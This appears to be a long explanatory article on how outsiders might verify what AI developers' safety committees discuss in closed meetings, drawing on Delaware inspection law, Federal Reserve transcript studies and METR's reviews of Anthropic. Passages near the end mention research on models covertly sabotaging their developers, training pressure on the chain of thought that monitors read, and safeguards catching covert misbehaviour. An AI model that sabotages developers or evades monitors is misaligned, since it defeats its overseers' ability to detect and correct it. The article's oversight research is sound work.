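A stockholder who was merely curious whether a safety committee had kept to its permitted topics would probably fail this test. A reputable news report that the committee had rushed a release to beat a rival, despite alarming test results, might be enough. Stockholders therefore cannot use Section 220 for routine checks. It resembles the Illinois complaint system, except that the complainant must be a stockholder and must persuade a court if the company resists. Straying from a list of topics that the board had merely published might not count as wrongdoing, but breaking a rule in the company's charter more plausibly would.

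### What the 2025 amendments changed

Until March 2025, section 220 did not define "books and records". Courts usually ordered companies to produce formal documents such as minutes, but sometimes ordered them to produce less formal records too. In a 2019 case involving Palantir, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to inspect emails because there was evidence that the company conducted business by email instead of through more formal channels.

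The amended statute lists nine categories of records. They include the charter, the bylaws, recent financial statements and the questionnaires that directors and officers complete about their independence. Two categories matter most for checking a board's discussions:

- minutes of any meeting of the board or its committees, and records of any action they took;
- materials that the board or a committee received "in connection with actions taken" by it.

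The wording on materials may leave a significant gap. If the invented committee heard the test results and took no action, a stockholder could demand the minutes but perhaps not the slides. If the committee had kept the short minute, the stockholder would have only two vague sentences to read.

When a company hands over documents, it may impose reasonable restrictions on their confidentiality and use, so a stockholder who reads the minutes will often be unable to tell the public what they contain. The company may also insist that everything it hands over counts as part of any later complaint, which stops a stockholder from quoting one damaging sentence without its context.

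The power to redact is a bigger obstacle to checking the scope claim. A company may black out anything that does not relate specifically to the stockholder's purpose. If the pension fund asked about the release decision, the company could properly remove an entry about the newspaper article as unrelated. The fund would see only permitted topics and could not tell what the removed text covered. A reader checking for forbidden topics needs to see the parts that seem irrelevant. Holmes and colleagues warn companies, however, that too many redactions can hurt them later, when they ask a court to dismiss a lawsuit.

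### What happens when minutes are missing

If a company has no minutes of a board meeting, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", but only to the extent necessary and essential to the stockholder's purpose. The statute does not define "functional equivalent", but in *Moran v. Unation, Inc.* (2025), Magistrate Wright interpreted it to mean documents that contain substantially the same information as the missing records and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions.

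The stockholder in that case was a former chief executive of Unation, an events platform, who said the company had withheld information from him even while he ran it. Unation did not defend the lawsuit. Wright inferred that a company that withheld minutes and accounts from its own chief executive probably lacked some of them, and ordered Unation to produce documents reflecting the board's deliberations, decisions or actions.

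The Delaware Code sets a stricter test for records outside the nine categories and their equivalents. A stockholder who wants such records needs a compelling reason to see them, and must also prove, to the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that those particular records are indispensable to the purpose. An August 2026 ruling shows how hard this test is to meet when the missing record concerns a closed discussion. Stockholders of Dayforce, a payroll software company, wanted to investigate its $12.3 billion sale to funds affiliated with the private equity firm Thoma Bravo. The board had met in executive sessions, the parts of a meeting that some or all managers leave, and the company acknowledged that it had no separate minutes for some of them. The stockholders argued that the company's account of the sale, sent to investors before they voted, described substantial discussions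 in those sessions, while the minutes noted only that the board had gone into executive session. They asked for emails and notes to fill the gaps.

In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Mitchell accepted that these gaps helped provide a credible basis for investigating. The magistrate refused the request for emails and notes because the stockholders had not proved that such records of the sessions existed or that they needed them. The stockholders won access to the financial forecasts the board had reviewed.

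This is difficult for outsiders, because someone who was not in the room can rarely identify a specific record of what happened there. Before the amendments, courts sometimes ordered companies to produce informal material when the minutes left out discussions that the company later described to its investors. If a board writes almost nothing about a closed session, a court is now less likely to order the company to hand over the board's emails. Later rulings may soften this result, because Mitchell was reporting as a magistrate and the parties can ask a judge to review a magistrate's conclusions.

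### Who has no right to read them?

Section 220 gives no inspection rights to customers, journalists, people harmed by a company's product or other members of the public. Some of them could obtain minutes by suing the company and demanding evidence, much as *Musk v. Altman* produced Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee. Regulators must rely on other powers, such as subpoenas. A company's charter may extend inspection rights to its bondholders, but few members of the public lend money to AI developers.

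Employment alone gives no inspection right. Employees who own shares count as stockholders, but those who hold only an option to buy shares don't until they exercise it. A company could ask employees to waive the inspection right when they receive stock, though Duane Morris, a law firm, describes a Delaware ruling that left open whether stockholders can waive it by contract.

OpenAI's investors face a further obstacle because the SSC belongs to the Foundation's board, and the Foundation, as a nonprofit, has no stockholders. Under section 220, an investor in OpenAI Group PBC could demand the PBC's own minutes and, under certain conditions, the records of companies that the PBC controls, but not those of an organization that controls the PBC. Investors therefore probably cannot use section 220 to get the SSC's minutes, even if they have strong grounds for suspicion.

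Directors have a much broader right. Any director may examine the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and the company has the burden of proving that the purpose is improper. A director who suspects that the minutes describe a meeting inaccurately can read them but still has a duty of confidentiality.

### What courts look for in minutes

Two Delaware cases about product safety show how judges use minutes. In 2015, the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. Jack Marchand, a stockholder, inspected the company's records before suing its directors. According to VanHofwegen's summary of *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports about listeria in the year before the outbreak, and Marchand said that the board minutes for that year contained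 no mention of them.

Marchand brought a *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case, which alleges that directors breached their duty of loyalty by failing to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. The trial court dismissed the claim because it thought Marchand was complaining that Blue Bell's monitoring had worked badly, not that the board had none. In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* summarizes the facts that supported an inference of bad faith: the board had no committee for food safety and no procedure for receiving regular reports on it, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the repeated positive tests.

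The Supreme Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it did not find that the directors had broken the law. But the case made gaps in minutes a legal risk for directors. If a plaintiff plausibly alleges that a board made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business, a court may infer that the directors did not act in good faith (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

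The Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning to Boeing in September 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019. It allowed stockholders to pursue claims that the directors had set up no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and had ignored warning signs between the two (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular agenda item, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary for law students. The case settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*).

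The law firm Weil Gotshal concluded from the Boeing decision that boards should document their oversight of safety in a form they can show to stockholders who request records under section 220 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, 2021). A court would probably regard the safety of an AI developer's models as being as central to its business as aircraft safety is to Boeing's, so the developer's directors have the same reason to make sure that safety appears in the minutes.

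In both cases the question was whether the directors had discussed safety enough, not whether a discussion had stayed within limits. If minutes don't mention safety, that suggests the directors didn't discuss it, because they benefit from recording such a discussion. Minutes that mention no forbidden topic are much weaker evidence for the scope claim, because directors benefit from leaving out a forbidden discussion.

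How much an outsider can learn from a subject's absence from the minutes depends on how often the secretary would leave out a discussion of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a board discussed a subject, and then finds no mention of it in the minutes. If the secretary would leave out a discussion of listeria 10% of the time, the chance that the board discussed it falls to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If the secretary would leave out a forbidden topic 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95), so the outsider has learned almost nothing.

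### What detailed minutes revealed in Israel

Researchers rarely get to read board minutes, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What Do Boards Really Do* (2011) uses minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held all or about half of the shares. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, and included 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. They were far more detailed than most American minutes. They recorded what each participant said, and nobody had removed sensitive passages before the researchers read them.

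Schwartz-Ziv sorted 2,459 items by hand and reviewed all the coding at least twice. She assigned each item to one of 23 topics and noted whether it was an update or a decision. She also recorded whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal, whether any director dissented, and whether the directors asked for more information or took an initiative of their own.

The boards mostly supervised management. On average, about 67% of the items at a company were supervisory, such as audits and financial reports. Directors departed wholly or partly from the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5% of decisions, and 3.3% of votes were not unanimous. They received more than one option in about 1% of cases. But in 63% of meetings they asked for further information, took an initiative, or voted against some part of a proposal.

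Minutes that recorded only decisions would have missed much of this activity, since 58% of items were updates that ended without a decision. At one company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board about it as an update. The directors never formally approved the choice, but they approved the legal papers two meetings later. If an AI developer's managers told a board committee about a model release as an update, a record of the committee's decisions might not mention it.

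The detailed minutes also revealed pressure that did not show in the votes. Two boards thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One demanded cuts. The other approved the budget after its chief executive said that interfering with it would come close to a vote of no confidence. Short minutes of that meeting could accurately have recorded only that the board discussed and approved the budget. An outsider checking a reasons rule would need the detailed minutes, and even those would show only the reasons people gave aloud.

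Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach still needed evidence besides the minutes for some important events. Four of the companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so during the year, and at least two of the departures looked voluntary from outside although the board had forced them. The researchers based their descriptions of these departures on short interviews with directors. They acknowledge that they could not observe conversations outside the boardroom unless the minutes mentioned them, though they believe that most of a board's activity took place inside it.

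A scope check could use a similar method, with a list of permitted topics in place of the 23 categories. Minutes of the Israeli committee meetings averaged 10.5 pages, so a safety committee that met monthly and kept equally detailed minutes would produce about 126 pages a year, a manageable amount to check. The study also shows that outsiders can read uncensored minutes and publish useful findings without exposing the companies, which confidentiality agreements barred the researchers from naming.

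The sorting depended on one person's judgment, and the researchers did not test whether a second reader would have put the same items in the same categories. This would matter a great deal for a scope check, since the Illinois disputes were often about whether a discussion of something like a new building still counted as a discussion of buying land. Boards at private AI developers may also behave differently from those of government-controlled companies, where ministers appoint the directors. The researchers argue that the difference is probably small, because the government-controlled boards were similar in size and composition to those of listed companies and interview studies elsewhere had found similar behavior.

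### Which claims can minutes support?

Minutes give the most support to the integrity claim. Once a board has approved them, there is an official text, and directors may have kept copies. An executive who later changed "dangerous" to "notable" would risk a director noticing the difference. But this protection starts only at approval, and suggesting the same change to a draft would be ordinary editing. The Delaware Code lets a company keep its minute books in almost any electronic form that it can convert into legible paper, and that provision does not require a log of changes.

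The claim that the minutes are complete depends mainly on the secretary's honesty and the directors' willingness to correct omissions. They may all have the same reason to leave something out, and a company can call an omission a reasonable choice about detail.

Minutes are much better at disproving the claim that the committee discussed only the five permitted items than at proving it. If the minutes record a discussion of the newspaper article, an outsider can be fairly confident that it took place, because the directors had no reason to invent it. If the minutes list only the five items, the directors may still have discussed something else without recording it.

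A company could make its minutes more informative without recording its meetings. It could note when each item began and ended, attach the slides even when the committee made no decision, and have every director sign a statement that the minutes include every subject the committee discussed. The signatures would make it harder for a director to blame a missing subject on drafting style, though they would not prevent a united board from lying.

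## Does a fuller record change what directors say?

A recording would be harder for a united board to falsify than signed minutes. The objection to fuller records is that directors might behave differently if they know someone may later listen. They might hide their doubts, for example by not admitting that they don't understand a test result. They might read prepared statements instead of answering one another. Or they might settle the matter beforehand in private calls and then act out their agreement in the meeting.

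If directors hid their doubts or read from prepared statements, the committee could make worse decisions, but the recording would still cover everything they discussed. The recording would no longer be complete if directors moved some of their discussions to private calls.

### What happened at the Federal Reserve in 1993

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and later recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and members could expect their future remarks to be published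 on the same terms.

LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) recounts that Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned that releasing transcripts would make the meetings "nearly unproductive". The members had not chosen the change and few expected it, so researchers could compare how they spoke before and after it.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and found that members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals less often after 1993. In a summary for VoxEU, they added that prepared statements had replaced off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions.

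Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency & Deliberation*, examined the same change in more detail. They followed the 19 people who were members in October 1993, using meetings from the four years before and after the change. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software that groups related words to estimate which subjects each member discussed. They analysed the reports on the economy, which members prepare in advance, separately from the debate on interest rates, where members respond to the chair's proposal.

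| Measure | Reports on the economy: average change | Interest-rate debate: average change | Interest-rate debate: extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% | No clear difference |
| Statements | No clear change | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% | +77.8% |

After the change, members spoke less often but for longer in the interest-rate debate, asked fewer questions and cited more figures. The average member made about one fewer statement per debate, down from 6.3.

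These averages could have other causes. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections, and the economy was changing too. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. The last column of the table shows the difference between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the change. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the test as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no differences.

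Newcomers appear to have prepared more. Compared with veterans, they cited more data and covered a wider range of subjects than before in their reports on the economy. In the interest-rate debate, they participated less, kept to fewer subjects and became more likely to go along with Greenspan. The evidence on agreement is the weakest, because the effect was small, about 3.5%, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the speech into 70 subjects instead of 40. Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent also showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

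To compare the effects of preparation and conformity, the researchers measured how well the subjects a member raised predicted what others discussed later. Newcomers gained influence by this measure, including over Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that preparation had added more information than conformity had removed. They did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Their measure also misses doubts that nobody voiced.

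### Less disagreement, better recommendations?

A committee whose members disagree less may still decide well. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) covers 347 FOMC meetings from 1970 to 2008. Governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time before the change, and that rate fell by about ten percentage points afterward. The rate among bank presidents fell by less than half as much.

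They then built a statistical model of what each member knew, which policies they preferred and how much they cared about looking competent. They estimated that members were more likely overall to recommend the right policy when they expected publication, although this benefit came in recessions and secrecy did better in booms. Publication helped overall mainly because members who leaned toward high or low rates suppressed that leaning to seem competent and unbiased. This result depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody can directly observe which policy was right.

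If the finding carries over to companies, a record could support a reasons rule. A director inclined to approve a release for commercial reasons might vote on safety grounds instead if someone might later review the discussion. Or the director might just learn to describe a commercial choice in safety terms.

### Did the real discussion move elsewhere?

The Fed studies provide the least evidence about private conversations, which matter most to the completeness claim. If a transcript shows less disagreement, members may have kept their doubts to themselves, or they may have raised them with the chair the day before. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which policy he was leaning toward.

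Hansen and colleagues left out the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan, to check whether such visits could explain their findings. Their main results became stronger. The visits probably did not cause the changes in how members spoke, but private discussion may still have changed.

The committee's members evidently did not move their debate to conference calls. In the period studied, 16 calls before the change included discussion of monetary policy, compared with only five after it. But staff transcribed some of the calls too, so members could not have relied on them to keep the debate private.

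A small safety committee could avoid a record more easily than the FOMC, which has 19 members spread across the country and follows a policy close to the Sunshine Act. Three directors could settle a question in two phone calls, so the Fed's experience may understate the risk for a company.

### A committee in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can see what committee members know and whether they are hiding it. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, recruited 132 students in Zurich. Pairs of students decided whether a hidden jar was blue or red, and their answer was blue unless both voted red. On average, one student in four knew the right color, while the rest had a clue that was correct only 55% of the time. A third student, the observer, judged how likely each member was to be well informed, and members earned more when the observer rated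 them more likely to be.

Pairs made the wrong decision 27.0% of the time when the observer saw only their decision, and 33.3% of the time when the observer could also follow the discussion and see the votes. This overall difference is small relative to its margin of error, but it combines two large and opposite effects. Errors rose from 25.8% to 50.7% when red was correct and fell from 28.3% to 15.8% when blue was correct. Fewer pairs agreed on red because members were reluctant to change their minds in front of the observer, since doing so revealed that they had been unsure.

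Members also hid their ignorance. In private, 91.5% told their partners how well informed they were, almost always truthfully. With the observer watching, only 49.5% did, and about half of those who claimed to be well informed were lying.

The effect on a safety committee would depend on what happens if the directors fail to agree. If a release needs their agreement, this behavior would cause more needless delays but fewer dangerous releases. If a release goes ahead unless they agree to stop it, the same behavior would increase the number of dangerous releases. The effect might be smaller among real directors, because they care about the outcome itself and the students had no financial reason to.

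In a third version of the experiment, the observer saw the votes but not the discussion. When red was correct, the error rate was still 46.1%, nearly as high as with full observation. Some well-informed members misled their partners, apparently to look better by comparison. Publishing each director's vote could therefore make directors less candid even if the discussion stayed secret.

### Publication, delay and sealed review

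People who object to recordings often treat three different arrangements as one. The evidence covers them unequally.

| Arrangement | Who learns what a director said | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Everyone, at once | The Zurich experiment, though only one observer watched |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, after a fixed period | The Federal Reserve, with a five-year delay |
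| Sealed review | One official, and only if a review takes place | None of these studies |

The Fed studies attribute their findings mainly to members' concern for their reputations. A sealed recording should inhibit directors less in this way, because future employers, journalists and rivals would not hear it. But the effect also depends on who reviews the recording. A director might speak freely if the reviewer were a retired judge who could report only whether the discussion stayed on permitted topics, but say very little if it were an attorney general who could sue the company.

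Directors must also believe that the recording will stay sealed. If a court could later order the company to give it to an opponent in a lawsuit, they might speak as if it will eventually be published. States that already require sealed recordings of closed sessions would be good places to measure how such recordings affect what people say.

### What lawyers advise about machine transcription

Software can now transcribe a board meeting and draft its minutes, so a full record takes little effort to produce. Boards are only beginning to consider these tools, according to Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026). Law firms and directors' bodies mostly advise caution. Their warnings that a fuller record could make directors less candid are professional judgments, not measurements of how directors behave. A law firm's job is also to limit its clients' legal exposure, not to help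 outsiders check on them.

In *Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes*, an article for the US National Association of Corporate Directors, Philip-Katyal (2026) warns that automated transcription may discourage directors from challenging management's assumptions. Goodwin similarly expects directors to speak more cautiously if they think someone may quote them in a lawsuit.

The tools also make mistakes. They can attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent one. Skadden, another law firm, notes that a transcript does not convey the tone that marks a joke. In a scope check, an invented sentence could falsely suggest that the committee had strayed from its permitted topics, and a missing one could hide that it had. A reviewer could check the transcript against the audio, but Debevoise's *AI Can Draft Board Minutes—But Should It?* (2025), the memo by Chandrasekhar and colleagues,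 points out that some tools produce a transcript without recording the audio.

It is unclear how far attorney-client privilege covers material that passes through an AI tool. In February 2026, a federal court in New York held that documents a criminal defendant created with a public AI tool were not privileged. The same month, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI queries of a woman representing herself, but under a separate rule for material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither case involved a board meeting. Goodwin advises boards not to use AI transcription for legal discussions, and Philip-Katyal would remove AI devices from the room.

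Companies would probably have to hand over recordings, transcripts and draft minutes in a lawsuit, according to Skadden. A company can delete such material on a routine schedule, but must keep anything relevant once a lawsuit becomes likely. California sued OpenAI in November, so OpenAI would probably have to keep any transcript relevant to that case.

Some of this advice would make outside checking harder. Goodwin recommends against keeping a transcript alongside the approved minutes, because an opponent could use the differences to argue that the company had sanitized the minutes. An outsider would need those same differences to test whether the minutes are complete. Goodwin also recommends clear rules for pausing transcription during executive sessions, where directors may speak most frankly about management.

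### Should directors expect a record anyway?

Supporters of recording can reply that directors whose decisions could endanger the public should expect their discussions to be recorded. If a safety committee wrongly approves a model that can break into hospital networks, the people harmed will have had no part in the decision. The FOMC also makes decisions that affect millions of people, and it has kept functioning for three decades while publishing transcripts of its meetings. Some states require local councils to record closed discussions of much smaller matters.

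The comparison with public officials is limited because stockholders can sue directly for breach of duty and use what directors say as evidence. A safety committee also depends on members being willing to raise half-formed worries, and at the Fed, new members withdrew most from debate. A record that silenced new members would defeat part of the purpose of appointing them.

The reply is convincing against a board that refuses to keep any record, but it does not justify publishing everything. The Fed evidence suggests that a committee can still function when its records are published after a delay, but that its members debate somewhat less openly. A sealed record would probably inhibit debate less, provided that directors trusted that it would stay sealed.

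### A record that does less harm

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, is a useful model. Its interest-rate committee came to hold a free discussion on the first day of its meetings and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues support this division because publishing the second day's transcripts encourages members to prepare their statements without making the first day's discussion sterile.

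A safety committee could divide its meeting in the same way. It would first discuss the test results freely, and each director would then give a short statement of reasons, which an auditor could read. To support the completeness claim, the company would have to record the free discussion too and keep that recording sealed. The reviewer would report only whether the committee had kept to permitted topics, without naming or quoting anyone. If the company paused the recording for legal advice, it could log the time and the reason so the reviewer would know how much was missing.

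Speaking order may also matter. At the Fed, newcomers raised more varied subjects during the reports on the economy, when Greenspan said little, and conformed more in the debate, which he opened. Preparation could also explain the difference, but a company would lose little by having directors write down their views before the meeting and asking the chair to speak last. The Zurich results support publishing the committee's decision without each director's vote.

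The company could also test the objection on its own board. The secretary could count the questions directors asked and the times they challenged management in several meetings before recording began and several after. A large drop would be a reason to change the arrangement, but a few meetings of a small committee could not reveal a modest effect.

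## Can an outsider with access vouch for a closed meeting?

An outsider who sat through a closed meeting, or listened to a sealed recording of all of it, could sign a statement that the directors kept to permitted topics. Auditors call such a statement an attestation. No AI developer is known to have agreed to one for its board meetings. The closest practice is METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic safety report. METR read the secret version and confirmed that everything missing from the public version fell under the company's two stated grounds for secrecy.

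### Three grades of assurance

Accountants have long had rules about how firmly they may word an attestation. International standards distinguish between reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures. American standards call reasonable assurance an examination and limited assurance a review.

An ordinary audit of company accounts provides reasonable assurance. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion directly, for example that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Because management's word alone is not enough, the auditor must test the evidence, perhaps by comparing the company's figures with its bank's.

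Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance. The auditor often mainly questions staff and checks the records for anything unusual, then concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is false. An auditor who looked at very little could write the same sentence, so readers need to know what work the auditor did.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant choose the steps beforehand. The accountant carries them out and reports the results, such as "we compared 40 entries with the list and all 40 matched", without giving an opinion.

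Suppose the invented safety committee spent ten minutes on the hostile newspaper article and left the discussion out of the minutes. An accountant who agreed only to compare the minutes with the list would truthfully report five matches. One giving limited assurance might question the secretary about the missing ten minutes, or might not notice them. One giving reasonable assurance would need to hear the discussion, because the minutes come from the people whose conduct is in question. If the company had only the minutes, the accountant should refuse to give an opinion.

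All assurance work also needs criteria that different people would apply in roughly the same way, and a topic as broad as "cybersecurity" would not provide them.

### A sentence that someone could sign

An attestation with reasonable assurance might read:

> In our opinion, the safety committee discussed only subjects on the list it published on 4 January during its closed session on 28 January 2027, from 10:00 to 12:00. This opinion does not cover 15 minutes of legal advice, which we did not hear.

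Each clause commits the signer to different evidence.

| Clause | What the signer must have seen or heard |
|---|---|
| "In our opinion" | Enough evidence for reasonable assurance, most of it from sources other than the directors' own accounts |
| "in its closed session on 28 January 2027, from 10:00 to 12:00" | The session itself, or a recording without unexplained gaps, along with calendar entries or call logs that confirm the times |
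| "the safety committee discussed only subjects" | The whole discussion outside the legal advice |
| "on the list it published on 4 January" | The list as it stood that day, and any notes on what its entries cover |
| "except during 15 minutes of legal advice" | A log of when the signer left or the recording stopped, and the lawyer's confirmation that the time went on legal advice |
| "that we did not hear" | Nothing, because the signer gives no opinion on the content of this part |

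The word "only" makes the sentence hard to vouch for. A signer who heard a few minutes about the test results can confirm that the committee discussed them, but would need to have heard the whole meeting to confirm that it discussed nothing off the list.

The signer's sentence does not cover private calls between directors. Even if every director declared in writing that there were none, the signer could report the declarations but not vouch that they were true.

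A signer who attends the meeting does not need to worry that a recording was edited. But a signer whose attention wanders cannot replay the discussion, and nobody can later check what the signer heard. With a recording, a second reviewer could repeat the work if the first reviewer's judgment were disputed.

If a meeting strays from its list of subjects, the signer could do what accountants do when they issue a qualified opinion, which confirms a claim apart from a stated exception. The signer could write that the committee kept to its list except for ten minutes on one other subject, without naming the subject. The company would have to agree beforehand that the signer will publish a result after every session. If the company could withhold unfavorable results, outsiders would see only clean attestations and learn much less from them.

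### How much would a sample show?

A company might let the signer read only part of the record, to limit how many secrets any one outsider learns. Suppose the committee's record of eight meetings has 40 entries, and two of them are off limits. A signer who picks ten entries at random has a 30/40 chance of missing the first and, having missed it, a 29/39 chance of missing the second. The chance of missing both is about 56%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 44%.

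| Entries read, out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one if two are off limits | Chance if only one is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 25% |
| 20 | 76% | 50% |
| 31 | 95% | 78% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. Someone who initially thought the record was equally likely to contain two off-limits entries or none would still put the chance of two at about 36% after reading ten clean entries, and at 20% after 20. The table's figures also hold only if the reader recognizes every off-limits entry in the sample. A reader who recognizes such an entry only 80% of the time would find at least one of the two in a sample of 20 about 64% of the time.

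All these figures fall to zero if the secretary never recorded the two discussions, even for a signer who reads every entry. A safety committee's record is short enough to read in full, so a company would need a good reason to insist on a small sample.

A sample of entries could reasonably support agreed-upon procedures, in which the signer reports how many entries they read and what they found. It would support limited assurance only alongside other work, such as interviews with staff who briefed the committee. A signer should hear everything before signing the sentence above.

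### METR's check on Anthropic's redactions

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the best example so far of an outsider vouching for what an AI developer kept secret. Anthropic had written a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. From August 2025, it let a small METR team read the full draft and a version with proposed redactions, and asked the team to comment publicly on them.

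METR considered what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance with transparency was reasonable, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were relatively small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that all of them fell under Anthropic's two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and judged the balance reasonable. It also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction.

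This is a claim about the scope of the hidden text. METR could make it with confidence because it had both the full and redacted versions and could compare them. A board meeting has no full version to compare against unless somebody records it.

To check the substance of the report, METR had to rely more on what Anthropic told it. It asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions about the models, and Anthropic's answers remain private. METR then sought interviews with employees who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, which is reassuring but limited evidence.

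Follow-up questions mattered more. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of bad intent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and parts of the report changed as a result. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. A director who ticks a box saying that a meeting stayed on topic could make the same kind of honest mistake, and nobody would find out without asking for the evidence.

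METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic review its text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR described an informal understanding that the review was meant to catch leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions.

A year later, the redactions were much heavier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying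 the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Readers have to take much of that assessment on METR's word, and they would have to take nearly all of an attestation about a closed meeting on the signer's word. It therefore helps to know whether a signer is willing to contradict the company, as METR has been. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

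### Anthropic's terms for METR

Developers and evaluators argued over publication rights before they agreed on any terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were, as of 5 October 2026, still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

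Anthropic announced its terms for METR ten days later. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR staff may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

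METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This right to comment would be valuable in a scope check, because it lets the outsider object to unjustified secrecy without disclosing confidential information.

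Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers narrow investigations that evaluators can publish only with the company's approval. A middle tier allows publication without approval but gives less access than METR has.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for the government, have legal powers and routinely read board minutes. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and the published terms do not mention minutes.

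### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze how models work internally during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

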